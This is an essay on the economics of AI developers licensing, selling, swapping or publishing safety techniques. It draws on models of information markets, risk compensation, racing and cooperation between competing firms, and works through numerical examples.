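The fees in the two-firm market are based on the assumptions that both firms know what a technique is worth and that the seller can tell who is using it. Both assumptions may be wrong for a method of preventing accidents. Also, most of the people such a method protects take no part in the sale.

### Showing a technique without giving it away

A buyer cannot tell what a method is worth until it has seen the method, and by then it no longer needs to pay. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a "fundamental paradox" in the demand for information. A lagging developer that read a full description of the leader's training method could decline the licence and use the method anyway.

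The seller could instead keep the method hidden. Arrow suggests that a buyer might then offer what similar information has been worth on average in the past. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes how sellers of the most valuable information then leave because the price is too low for them, which lowers the average further.

In the two-firm market, a technique that cuts the laggard's cost from 40 to 20 is worth 533 to the laggard, but sharing it costs the leader 400 in profit. If half the techniques on offer work that well and half do nothing, the laggard will pay at most 267 for one it cannot inspect. A leader with a working technique will not sell at that price, so only the useless ones stay on the market. A fixed fee can suit both firms only if the laggard is at least 75% sure that the technique works.

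Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, replies that a buyer can know in advance whether information is relevant to it. A developer whose model is repeatedly jailbroken, for example, knows that it wants a better filter before seeing one. The buyer doubts whether the seller has the knowledge and will hand it over honestly. A seller with a good research record should therefore find it easier to get a fair price.

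*Expropriation and Inventions* (Anton and Yao 1994) shows how a seller without legal protection can still earn something. An inventor reveals an invention to one of two competing firms for free, and the firm then pays the inventor not to tell its competitor. Suppose both firms have a cost of 60 and the technique would cut it to 20. A firm that alone has the technique drives its rival out and earns 1,600, but it earns only 711 if both have it. *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (Anton and Yao 2005) explains that the inventor can hold out for roughly what a firm earns when both have the invention, so the payment here would be about 711.

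This arrangement is bad for the public when the invention is a safety technique, because the first firm is paying to keep its competitor's system less safe. The threat to tell the competitor also fails if the firm believes the inventor wants every system to be safe, since it would then expect the inventor to share the technique anyway. The threat is less useful to a leading developer than to an independent inventor, because each competitor the developer tells may take some of its customers.

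A seller can also give away part of an idea to prove the value of the rest. In Anton and Yao (2002), in *The Sale of Ideas*, the seller publishes some of its knowledge, and two buyers then bid for what it has held back. The seller also puts up a stake, which it forfeits if the winning buyer's product earns nothing. A seller with little left to reveal would lose its stake more often, so the offer is harder for a fraud to imitate. The seller's average payment is

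$$W\left(\frac{\theta}{\alpha}-1\right)$$

where *W* is the stake, α is a buyer's chance of success with its own knowledge, and θ is its chance with everything the seller knows.

For example, suppose the idea would raise a buyer's chance of success from 20% to 60%, and success is worth 1,000 to a firm that achieves it alone. With a stake of 100, the seller publishes enough to raise the chance to 40% and sells the rest for 200. With a stake of 50, it must publish enough to raise the chance to 50% and earns only 100. A seller with nothing to stake has to publish everything and earns nothing. A small safety start-up could be in that position, but a large developer would not.

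Anton and Yao find that if a patent covers one part of the idea, the seller earns more by selling that part first. The proceeds increase the stake it can offer when it sells the unprotected part.

Buyers often refuse confidentiality agreements, which might otherwise be a simpler solution. *Attracting Skeptical Buyers* (Anton and Yao, 2008) cites a survey of 243 corporations in which nearly half would not examine an unsolicited idea until the inventor had waived confidentiality. A firm that turns an idea down may later be sued over something it developed itself, and a court would have to work out who knew what, and when. AI developers often work on the same safety problems, so they have good reason to worry about such lawsuits.

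*NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that AI agents inspect the invention instead. The buyer and the seller each send an agent into secure hardware that neither firm can look into. If the agents agree on a price, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes the invention. Real hardware can leak, so the scheme splits the invention among several hardware providers. Even then, as *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) explains, it fully protects only inventions below a certain value, and the seller of a more valuable one should reveal just part of it.

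The scheme would probably suit a filter, which an agent could test on sample prompts. To judge a training method, the agents might need to train a model inside the sealed environment, which would be far more expensive.

### Paying for an accident that does not happen

The stake in Anton and Yao's model works because a court can check whether a product made a profit. A court would have much less evidence of whether a technique prevents rare disasters. Suppose a working technique cuts the yearly risk of a disaster from 5% to 3%, and the laggard agrees to pay only if the year passes without one. The seller would collect the fee 97% of the time if the technique works and 95% of the time if it is worthless.

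The firms would also learn very slowly from experience. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in annual risk from 5% to 3%, at the usual level of statistical significance, they would need about 1,500 years of operation with the technique and another 1,500 without it, summed across all developers. They would need even more for a smaller risk.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited. This makes it easier for a seller to exaggerate a technique's benefit and for a buyer to dismiss it.

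A safety technique is easier to price when it prevents frequent failures. A developer can count successful jailbreaks before and after installing a filter, and it may know roughly what complaints and lost customers cost. But it cannot tell from the count how much harm the blocked answers would have done.

### Hidden use and weak patents

A royalty spares the laggard from paying a large sum for something it has not tried. But the leader can collect it only if it knows how much the laggard uses the technique. If a filter runs on the leader's servers, the leader can count the requests. But the laggard would use a training method in-house, and the finished model may show little sign of it. Anton and Yao point out that even if the firms went to court, a third party would struggle to verify what the seller had handed over, especially if the buyer could plausibly have developed it alone.

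Hidden use is most damaging when the laggard is far behind, because the firms then need a royalty. If the laggard's cost is 55, no fixed fee suits both firms, but a royalty of 34 on each unit that uses the technique would let the leader earn 1,580. If the laggard uses the technique secretly, it pays no royalty, its cost falls to 20, and the leader earns only 711.

The leader could charge the royalty on everything the laggard sells, so that the laggard would gain nothing by hiding its use of the method. The leader would then have to check the laggard's sales figures instead. The laggard could also cancel the licence after a few months and secretly keep using the method.

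A patent would give the leader a legal claim against a laggard that did this, but patents protect knowledge poorly. Arrow describes a researcher who discovers that a metal resists high heat. Another inventor who then tests related metals is also using the discovery, and Arrow thought patent laws would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle" to make everyone in that position pay. Similarly, a developer that hears of a rival's success with synthetic training documents could write different ones.

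Few firms rely on patents. *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights* (Jovanovic and Wang, 2025) summarises surveys which found that only about 18% of US firms that do research seek any patent protection. Fewer than 1.5% of patents lead to litigation, and about 0.1% reach trial. These figures cover American industry in general, and AI developers may behave differently.

To get a patent, an inventor must publish details that help imitators. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) argues that when legal protection is limited, the greater threat of imitation offsets the value of disclosure. A court may also rule the patent invalid if a competitor challenges it, which *Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information* (Anton and Yao) describes as a real possibility for a substantial fraction of patents. A developer would probably rather keep a training method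 secret than patent it, but then it has to find a way to show the method to buyers.

Firms that license patents often use a rule of thumb that gives the owner 25% of the licensee's profits. In the two-firm market, a laggard that has cut its cost from 40 to 20 earns 711, so the rule would set the fee at 178. That is less than half of what the leader loses by sharing, so a leader that competes with its licensee would reject the fee.

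### How two firms would split the gain

Suppose the firms get past these obstacles and bargain as equals. As before, *R* is the laggard's whole gain before any payment, including its benefit from lower risk. *L* is the profit the leader loses, and *B* is the leader's own benefit from having a safer rival. If the transfer itself costs nothing, the laggard will pay up to *R* and the leader will accept anything above *L* − *B*. The fee that splits the surplus evenly lies halfway between:

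$$P=\frac{R+L-B}{2}$$

If neither developer benefits from lower risk, the laggard whose cost starts at 40 pays a fee of (533 + 400)/2, or about 467. If lower risk is worth 100 to the leader and 40 to the laggard, the fee is (573 + 400 − 100)/2, or about 437. The leader's benefit lowers the fee by 50, and the laggard's raises it by 20.

So a leader receives a lower fee if the laggard knows that the leader cares about the laggard's safety. Such a leader still gains more from the deal in total than one that would not be hurt by an accident at its rival (137 instead of 87). The fee would rise to 487 if the leader could convince the laggard that such an accident would not hurt the leader, but this would be difficult for a developer that regularly warns the public about AI disasters.

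If the leader's benefit is larger than its lost profit, the leader may collect no fee. With a benefit of 500, the formula gives a fee of 217. But the leader would rather give the technique away than see the deal fail, and a laggard that realises this can wait to get it for free.

The laggard's doubts also lower the fee. If it thinks the technique has a 70% chance of working, its expected gain falls from 573 to 401, and an even split gives a fee of 351. If it puts the chance below 52%, it would offer less than the leader's minimum of 300.

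The formula can give a negative fee, in which case the leader pays. In the earlier example of a filter that raises the laggard's cost from 20 to 21, the laggard loses 35 and the leader gains 18 in sales. If the lower risk is worth another 100 to the leader and nothing to the laggard, then under an even split the leader pays the laggard about 77 to run the filter. The leader would then need to check that the laggard was running it.

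### When the public gains most

The formula leaves out benefits to anyone other than the two firms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of people using AI systems to make intimate images of others without their consent. A filter that prevented this would mainly help potential victims, who may never have dealt with either firm.

Whether a sale happens can depend on the omitted benefit of lower risk. If the laggard's cost is 55, it gains 700 from the technique and the leader loses 758. Together they lose 58, so no fixed fee would suit both. If lower risk is worth 100 to the leader and 40 to the laggard, a sale becomes possible again. The laggard would pay up to 740 and the leader would accept 658, so they would split the difference at 699. A sale is possible whenever the two firms' risk benefits total more than 58 and both firms believe in them.

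Now suppose lower risk is worth nothing to the firms but 500 to the public. The fixed-fee deal still fails, even though customers and the public would gain 1,054 and the firms would lose only 58.

Liability would make some of the public's benefit count in the negotiation, because the laggard would pay for the technique to avoid having to compensate victims. But the laggard cannot pay victims more than it has. On figures from early 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* found it plausible that many AI start-ups would be unable to cover a $20 billion claim. Liability can also increase the leader's advantage and make the leader less willing to sell, as the earlier example of a new liability law showed.

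### Tests, premiums, prizes and public purchase

An independent tester could examine the technique, try it on the laggard's model and report the result without revealing the method. The evidence that this would work is mostly theoretical. Anton and Yao suggest that an intermediary such as a venture capitalist could value an invention and would be less tempted to steal it than a direct buyer. They also describe a model by Biais and Perotti in which an inventor needs the opinions of two experts. An expert who stole the idea would still need the other's opinion, and the other expert might then steal it.

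Such a tester could measure how much a filter reduces successful jailbreaks. Anthropic measured a drop for its filters, but it was testing its own product. A good test would remove much of the buyer's doubt about a filter, but less of the doubt about a method for preventing catastrophes, because no tester can stage a catastrophe.

An insurance premium would put a monetary value on a reduction in risk. If an insurer would owe 2,000 after a disaster at the laggard, cutting the risk from 5% to 3% saves it 40 on average. The insurer could lower the laggard's premium by that amount, giving the laggard a figure to use in the negotiation. Insurers have the same shortage of data as everyone else, but they lose money if their estimates are too optimistic.

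*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* collects cases from other industries in which insurers rewarded safer technology. It also cites critics who found that insurers encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information. According to the paper, insurance is likely to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the customers, where market pressure is weakest.

A prize would pay the inventor without charging anyone who uses the technique. Arrow argued that any charge to users leaves knowledge underused, and that an ideal socialist economy would completely separate the inventor's reward from any such charge. He stated this as a principle and did not test it.

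The British government offered a prize in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea. *NDAI Agreements* recalls that the clockmaker John Harrison, whose chronometer solved the problem, faced prolonged tribunals and needed a personal plea to the king. His judges could at least test the clock on a voyage and measure its error. Judges of a prize for better jailbreak filters could run a similar trial, but no such trial exists for a technique meant to prevent a disaster that may never come.

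A government could pay the leader to publish a technique it already has. When the laggard's cost is 55 and the firms themselves gain nothing from lower risk, the leader would want at least 758. The government could instead add a little over 58 to what the laggard pays for a private licence. This would be far cheaper but would protect only one firm's customers and bystanders, whereas publication could reach every developer.

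The government might recover part of the cost from the developers that benefit. In Tsoy's model, the firms that use an AI model are sometimes willing to pay the provider jointly for more safety, but each negotiates its own fee, so they never make the extra payment. Tsoy suggests that a regulator could subsidise the provider and fund part of the subsidy by taxing the companies involved. The result is theoretical, and Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks.

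Jovanovic and Wang offer some support for wide release. They fitted a model of how ideas spread to 18 American industries, including cars and personal computers. In the model, slowing the spread of an idea increased innovators' returns but left society worse off. But when imitators could copy for free, firms invested too little in new ideas, so a government that wanted published techniques would still have to pay for them. The model leaves out harm to bystanders, and including it would strengthen the case for both paying for techniques and releasing them.

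The public buyer would still have to decide what a technique was worth, and the leader would have an incentive to overstate its losses. The buyer could pay part of the price on publication and the rest as other developers adopt the technique. Those developers would owe no royalty, so they would have no reason to hide that they were using it.

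## Whether the rival becomes safer or only faster

A competitor that receives a safety technique can run the same system with less danger, or build a more powerful system and accept as much danger as before. Economists call the second response risk compensation. Unlike free-riding, it can happen even if the competitor continues its own safety research.

If a rival uses all the extra safety to move faster, the developer that shared the technique has a stronger competitor and as much reason as before to fear a disaster, and bystanders are no safer.

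### A developer that chooses its own speed

The following illustration simplifies a model from *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. A single developer chooses how capable to make its system. If nothing goes wrong, a system of capability *p* is worth *p* to the developer. A disaster leaves it with nothing. The chance of avoiding a disaster is $e^{-kp}$, where *k* is the risk per unit of capability, so the developer expects to gain

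$$p\,e^{-kp}$$

A 1% increase in capability raises the system's value by 1% and lowers the chance of survival by about *kp*%. The developer therefore stops increasing capability when *kp* = 1, so it chooses *p* = 1/*k*. Its chance of survival is then $e^{-1}$, or 37%, whatever *k* is.

A technique that halves *k* leads this developer to double its capability, and the chance of survival stays at 37%. The developer's expected gain doubles, so it would accept the technique. Customers might also benefit from the more capable system, but people who only want to avoid the disaster gain nothing.

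Now suppose the developer cannot build a system with a capability above 1, perhaps because it has too few chips. With *k* at 0.5, it would like a capability of 2 but can only build 1, and its chance of survival is 61%. If a technique halves *k* to 0.25, capability stays at 1 and the chance of survival rises to 78%. All of the benefit goes to safety because the developer was already building the most capable system it could.

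The model has so far treated having no AI system as being as bad as a disaster. A real company has something to lose. If carrying on without the system is worth 1 to the developer, it maximises $(p+1)e^{-kp}$ instead, and builds nothing at all when *k* is 1 or more:

| Risk per unit of capability (*k*) | Survival with no limit on capability | Survival if capability cannot exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|
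| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 61% |
| 0.25 | 47% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 90% |

The first improvement in safety makes a disaster more likely in both columns, because the developer then builds something it would otherwise have left alone. *Notes on risk compensation* compares this with the history of flight. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would use them, so there would be fewer crashes. Once people were flying regularly, further safety work made each flight much safer, since airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

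Whether the rival becomes safer or only faster therefore depends on whether anything besides the fear of disaster limits its speed, such as a shortage of computing power, a law, or a promise of restraint given in return for the technique. *The IAEA Solution* models such an exchange between states.

Giving a technique away is much harder to justify if the rival offsets even part of the safety gain by moving faster. In the earlier example, a leader that gave up 400 in profit to cut the risk of disaster from 5% to 3% needed to have about 18,300 more at stake. If the rival's extra speed brought the risk back up to 4%, the leader would need about 37,300 more, and a still larger amount if the faster rival also took some of its customers.

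### Evidence from cars, sport and AI

The best-known evidence is a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The evidence is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, according to *Notes on risk compensation*. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a study that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play.

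Many other studies, including some that followed up Peltzman's, found little or no compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests they may have missed part of the effect because drivers take time to notice that their cars are safer and change their habits. The essay still predicts only partial compensation in most cases. Racing may be an exception because a little more speed can win, and in that respect it resembles competition between AI developers more than ordinary driving does.

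The essay's AI example is RLHF, which made models more reliable and so may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. This is plausible, but the essay includes no measurement of the effect.

One reader commented that AI developers were not holding back much for safety, so they had little restraint to abandon. The essay makes a similar guess but predicts that restraint will grow as systems become more dangerous. There are signs of this. Fudenberg and Koh report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities, and that the leaders of several other American AI firms supported him. If developers slow down because they fear accidents, a new safety technique becomes more likely to speed them up again.

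A developer that overestimates a shared safety technique is especially likely to respond by moving faster, and may take on more danger than the technique removes. Sharing the technique along with the tests it failed would reduce this problem.

### Safety breakthroughs in a race

Competition gives developers another reason to use safety gains to move faster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model of this trade-off by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. In the model, each company chooses between a safer system and a more capable one. A breakthrough then makes systems safer at any given level of capability, and every company learns about it. The companies respond by giving up safety for capability to beat one another, which can cancel the whole benefit.

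Companies cannot respond to a safety improvement by making their systems more capable if they have reached a "performance boundary", the level beyond which more capability is prohibitively expensive. Safety improvements then always reduce risk. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be at the boundary already. If companies are far from the boundary because they are being careful, a small safety improvement may achieve nothing, and only a large one is sure to help.

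A breakthrough can even leave the total risk higher than before. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice because it requires an improvement that works at every level of capability and a particular formula for who wins. The model could also understate the risk, because it leaves out the chance that safety research will help researchers push the boundary outwards, which would give companies at the boundary room to speed up.

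*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) reaches a similar result for two states racing to use a dangerous technology. Each can act now or wait until it understands the technology better. Up to a point, making the technology safer can increase the total risk, because states stop waiting or choose a more dangerous version. Beyond that point, every improvement reduces the risk. Bitter enemies reach the point sooner because a smaller improvement is enough to make them use the more dangerous version, which leaves them less room to offset further improvements by taking more risk.

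This suggests that sharing a safety technique with a reckless rival can be safer than sharing it with a careful one, provided the reckless rival uses the technique. A careful rival is holding back more for safety reasons, so it has more room to speed up once it has the technique.

### Help that brings a laggard closer

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Mckay Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, examines what happens when one competitor receives help. Developer *i* divides its computing power between safety, $X_{s,i}$, and performance, $X_{p,i}$. These produce

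$$s_i=A_i\,X_{s,i}^{\alpha}\,p_i^{-\theta},\qquad p_i=B_i\,X_{p,i}^{\beta}$$

Here $s_i$ is the level of safety and $p_i$ the level of performance. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each, while α and β measure how quickly the results grow with computing power. The safety tax depends on θ, and when θ is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe.

Each developer wins a prize with probability equal to its share of total performance. In the main version of the model, developer *i* avoids causing a disaster with probability $s_i/(1+s_i)$, and a disaster caused by either developer destroys the prize and hurts both.

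The paper examines the effect of giving one developer cheaper computing power. When θ is high, helping the laggard is worse for safety than giving the leader the same help, because the two become more evenly matched and both cut corners to win. When θ is low, helping the leader is worse, because it widens the gap and pushes the laggard to cut corners. According to the paper, the high-θ case is more likely. Very generous help to one developer makes a disaster almost impossible, since its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without risking its lead.

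Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, adds that a small lead can be especially dangerous because the laggard is tempted to trade safety for a chance to catch up. All these results come from solving the model numerically under many sets of assumptions, so they are patterns across those cases rather than proven results.

A shared safety technique would raise the laggard's *A*, its productivity at making systems safe, whereas cheap computing power can be used for safety or speed. The paper leaves the sharing of insights to future research, but its equations allow a rough calculation. Suppose α and β are 0.5, θ is 1, *B* is 1 for both firms, and each firm would lose as much in a disaster as the prize is worth. The leader's technique gives it an *A* of 20, while the laggard's is 10.

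| | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| The leader keeps the technique | 14.3% |
| The leader shares it, and neither firm changes its spending | 10.4% |
| The leader shares it, and both firms adjust | 11.9% |

Nearly 40% of the benefit of sharing disappears because the laggard moves some of its computing power from safety to performance, and the leader also puts slightly more into performance to stay ahead. Sharing still makes a disaster less likely, so the paper's warning about helping a laggard does not automatically apply to techniques that improve only safety.

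### When safety knowledge grows faster

Sharing might also make firms more willing to slow down if it helped the whole industry learn about safety faster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms are in danger only when their capabilities exceed safety knowledge. If that knowledge advances at speed *g*, where 1 is a firm's maximum development speed, two firms can avoid danger by advancing together at speed *g*. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing.

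In the simplest case, any firm ahead of safety exposes both to the same constant risk of disaster, λ, per unit of time. Let *a* be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *b* the rate at which it shrinks as the rival's grows. Pacing can last if

$$\lambda\ge(1-g)(a-b)$$

and permanent racing can last if

$$\lambda\le(1-g)\,a$$

With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and a risk of 0.4, the firms will race if safety advances at half the maximum speed. At a speed of 0.7, both racing and pacing are possible. At 0.85, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival kept going.

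Racing is harder to rule out if the danger grows as firms get further above the safety level. Faster safety progress then reduces the advantage of racing over pacing, but it also makes racing less dangerous, because firms that race do not get as far ahead of safety. The first effect is at least as strong as the second, so pacing becomes possible in more circumstances. But if the danger grows slowly enough with distance, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do.

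When both outcomes are possible, both firms would usually prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Faster safety progress would not by itself change what each firm expects the other to do.

Secrecy makes pacing even harder. A firm can build a lead with unreleased internal models before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track internal progress would help.

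In this model, safety knowledge advances on its own, so treating shared techniques as a faster *g* is an inference. That inference fits published methods better than a private licence to one rival, because both firms in the model benefit from the same knowledge.

The timing of sharing may also matter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models safety research as building knowledge that lowers the danger at every later level of capability. A developer that slows down reaches each level with more knowledge but spends more months there, and every month carries some risk. A technique from a competitor would add to the developer's knowledge without the extra months, and would protect more stages of development if it arrived early.

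### How people behave in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how 338 people recruited online responded to competition. Each played a company racing against one rival. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

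The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. That risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The clearest pattern in the 2,888 decisions after the first round was that players imitated their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when the opponent had played unsafe.

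The effect of falling behind was weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and an analysis that excluded players' first-round choices found a smaller effect that was not significant. For a player who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

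The experiment also offers some evidence against risk compensation, since players facing a maximum risk of 60% made unsafe choices about as often as those facing 90%. Players facing a maximum risk of 10% chose unsafe development somewhat more often, but the difference after the first round was not statistically significant.

The researchers had predicted that higher risk would make players more careful, but the data did not support this. They found the effects of imitation and race position only in later, exploratory analyses. The players also endangered only themselves. Still, the results suggest that a leader's conduct matters alongside the technique it shares, because a rival that sees the leader cutting corners may do the same.

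### Who adopts a shared technique

Some people argue that safety research without regulation can make a disaster more likely because developers adopt its results unevenly. Cautious developers add the new safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and pull ahead. The reckless developers then attract more investment and use their stronger models to speed up their own research, so the most powerful system ends up being one built without the safeguards.

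Publishing a safety technique can increase the risk of disaster if the technique slows down the developers who use it enough. Suppose a cautious and a reckless developer are equally likely to win a race, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The risk is 10% if the cautious one wins and 20% if the reckless one does, so the average risk is 15%. A published technique halves the cautious developer's risk to 5% but slows it down, and the reckless developer ignores it. If the cautious developer's chance of winning falls to 40%, the average risk drops slightly, to 14%. If it falls to 30%, the average risk rises to 15.5%. In this example, publication increases the risk if the cautious developer's chance of winning falls below one in three.

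Many techniques make safety cheaper, as Anthropic's newer filters did. Publishing one would help cautious developers keep up, because they already pay for expensive safeguards. A reckless developer would also adopt a technique whose effects customers notice, as RLHF shows. And a cautious developer can turn down a technique that would make it lose the race.

Uneven adoption is a more serious worry when research shows that developers need to do more work, for example when a new evaluation reveals that a common safeguard fails. A responsible company may feel obliged to fix the problem, while its competitor saves the money. Regulation that required both to fix it would remove the competitor's advantage.

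Helping the more cautious firm can also backfire. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* compares firms that differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. Under many assumptions, giving cheap computing power to the less cautious firm improves safety more than giving it to the cautious one. The less cautious firm feels less pressure to cut corners once it is ahead, and the cautious firm will not sacrifice much safety to catch up. If firms differ instead in how easy they think safety is, and only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the cautious firm is better when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy.

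These results concern computing power, which any firm would accept. A reckless rival may refuse a safety technique, so a leader that wants such a rival to adopt one should choose a technique that is almost no burden to use.

### Techniques that also improve performance

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that people easily mistake better performance for better safety. A language model that gets more facts right misleads fewer users, and an image classifier that makes fewer mistakes looks safer. But the more accurate classifier may make a surveillance system more effective, and so increase the harm the whole system can do.

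Dual-use techniques, which improve both safety and performance, create a further problem in a race. The equations from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* can illustrate this too. Under the same assumptions, suppose the leader's technique has doubled its safety productivity, *A*, from 10 to 20 and its performance productivity, *B*, from 1 to 2. The laggard has an *A* of 10 and a *B* of 1.

Before sharing, the chance of disaster is 16.0%. If the laggard received a technique that improves safety and performance equally, and neither firm changed its spending, the chance would stay the same, because the laggard's system would be twice as capable and correspondingly harder to make safe. But sharing leaves the firms evenly matched, so the leader becomes less careful and the chance rises to 16.7%. The increase is small and depends on the assumptions. If the technique improved only safety, sharing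 it would make a disaster less likely.

A more capable developer might give up some of its advantage for safety. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that capability research can increase a reasonable developer's safety budget if returns diminish. A developer whose model is already very useful can more easily give up a little usefulness. This is less likely to help when every competitor gets the technique, since none of them gains a lead to trade for safety.

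Developers can partly avoid these problems by choosing what to share. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests favouring work that makes the systems companies are about to release much safer, without doing the same for more powerful systems that they are holding back out of caution. A filter for known jailbreaks of current models fits this description better than a general training method. The essay also acknowledges a reason to do the opposite. Developers already work hard on the safety of their next release, so outside help may only replace some of the work they would have done anyway.

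## Trading techniques for techniques, or for restraint

Two developers can swap safety techniques without agreeing on a price for them. A developer can also share a technique in exchange for restraint, meaning its competitor's promise not to pursue the most dangerous work. Neither deal involves money, so each firm has to trust the other to keep its side.

### Engineers at rival steel mills

The classic study of such barter is von Hippel's *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), based on interviews with managers at 11 American minimill companies, which make steel from scrap. Managers at ten of them said their engineers routinely traded know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some firms trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help a competitor set up unfamiliar equipment.

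A trade usually began when an engineer with a problem phoned an acquaintance at another firm. The acquaintance refused if the answer seemed vital to their own firm's competitive position. Otherwise they helped, provided the caller seemed likely to be useful one day. Nobody kept a tally, but managers insisted that favours be returned. Chaparral Steel, for example, let competitors visit its plant only if they let Chaparral visit theirs.

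The eleventh company, Quanex, refused to trade. It said it had nothing to learn from the minimills, though some minimills disputed this. It also saw speciality steel makers as its real competitors, and said secrecy was normal among them.

Even the firms that traded kept some things back. One firm earned an extra $140 a ton for several years from a new way of rolling steel, until its production staff infuriated the sales department by explaining the method to a competitor at a trade meeting.

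Aerospace engineers shared most know-how freely, but stopped when a large government contract was coming up and resumed once it was awarded. *Cooperation Between Competing Firms* (von Hippel, 1986) describes the same habit among oil company geologists before auctions of drilling rights. Competitors could have worked out the information themselves, but not before the deadline. AI developers might similarly share filters most of the time but withhold them just before a launch.

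Von Hippel also cites chemical companies sharing what they knew about the hazards of dioxin as a case where spreading knowledge may benefit the competing firms themselves. But outside steel, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Trading seemed common among aerospace firms but rare among powdered-metal companies.

### When a swap pays

In von Hippel's model, a firm makes a profit of *R* from a technique that its trading partner also has, and an extra Δ*R* if it keeps the technique to itself. Two firms with one technique each make *R* + Δ*R* apiece if they don't trade and 2*R* apiece if they do, so both gain from trading if *R* is greater than Δ*R*. This is likely for most know-how, because a competent rival could develop it anyway with some time and money.

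In the two-firm market from earlier sections, a firm's sales rise by two thirds of a unit for each unit of cost it saves, and fall by one third for each unit its rival saves. A swap therefore raises a firm's profit if the technique it receives lowers its cost per unit by more than half as much as the technique it gives lowers the rival's.

Suppose both firms have a cost of 30, and each has a technique that would save the other 10. The table shows what one firm earns:

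| | Rival shares | Rival keeps its technique |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares | 711 | 400 |
| Firm keeps its technique | 900 | 544 |

If both share, each earns 711 instead of 544. The price falls from 53.3 to 46.7, which is worth another 333 to customers.

A laggard with little to offer is in a weaker position. If the laggard's technique would save the leader only 4 while the leader's would save the laggard 10, the leader loses by swapping. Von Hippel (1986) found that steelmakers with a lot of know-how chose partners that had as much to offer. In some other industries, the most innovative large companies, such as IBM in computers and Kraft in cheese, seemed to stop their employees from trading know-how.

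One reason may be that equal swaps reduce a firm's relative lead. A firm with six techniques has 20% more than a rival with five. If each then gets five more by trading with other firms, the first has 11 and the rival has 10, so the lead falls to 10%.

Leading AI developers might trade safety techniques with one another and leave out the smaller ones. This would make sense for the leaders, but the public would still be exposed to risks from the developers that most needed help and had nothing to trade for it.

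### Whether sharing changes who wins

Scientists compete too, and the first to make a discovery usually gets all the credit. In *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, Strevens (2017) asks why they would still agree to share their findings. "Communism" here is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the norm that scientific knowledge belongs to everyone.

Strevens answers that sharing can bring a discovery closer without changing who is likely to make it. This happens, for instance, if sharing speeds up every competitor by the same factor or brings each one's success forward by the same amount of time.

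A simple race shows why this matters. If a firm makes breakthroughs at an average rate of *a* per year and its rival at a rate of *b*, the firm wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). A prize of 100, discounted at 10% a year, is worth 100*a*/(*a* + *b* + 0.1) to it on average. Let the leader's rate be 0.6 and the laggard's 0.4:

| | Leader's chance of winning | Average wait | Worth to leader | Worth to laggard |
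|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 60% | 12 months | 54.5 | 36.4 |
| Sharing doubles both rates | 60% | 6 months | 57.1 | 38.1 |
| Sharing raises the leader's rate by 20% and the laggard's by 80% | 50% | 8 months | 46.8 | 46.8 |

Both firms gain when sharing speeds them up equally. When sharing helps the laggard more than the leader, the leader loses and will keep its research secret. The laggard then has no reason to share either.

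Even in the equal case, each firm would most like to receive without giving, so Strevens proposes a social contract in which everyone promises to share. A promise to share everything is cruder than one that asks more of the stronger competitors, but easier to keep track of because nobody has to measure each one's contribution.

AI developers would probably not sign a contract to share all their research. The leader usually knows it is ahead and has more to give. Even a company unsure of its position may be reluctant, since people who run successful companies tend to believe theirs will win.

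A contract limited to safety research is more plausible. If a technique makes a system safer without making either developer faster, their odds of winning the race stay the same and both gain from the lower risk. Each could keep its capability research secret, which might also slow the race.

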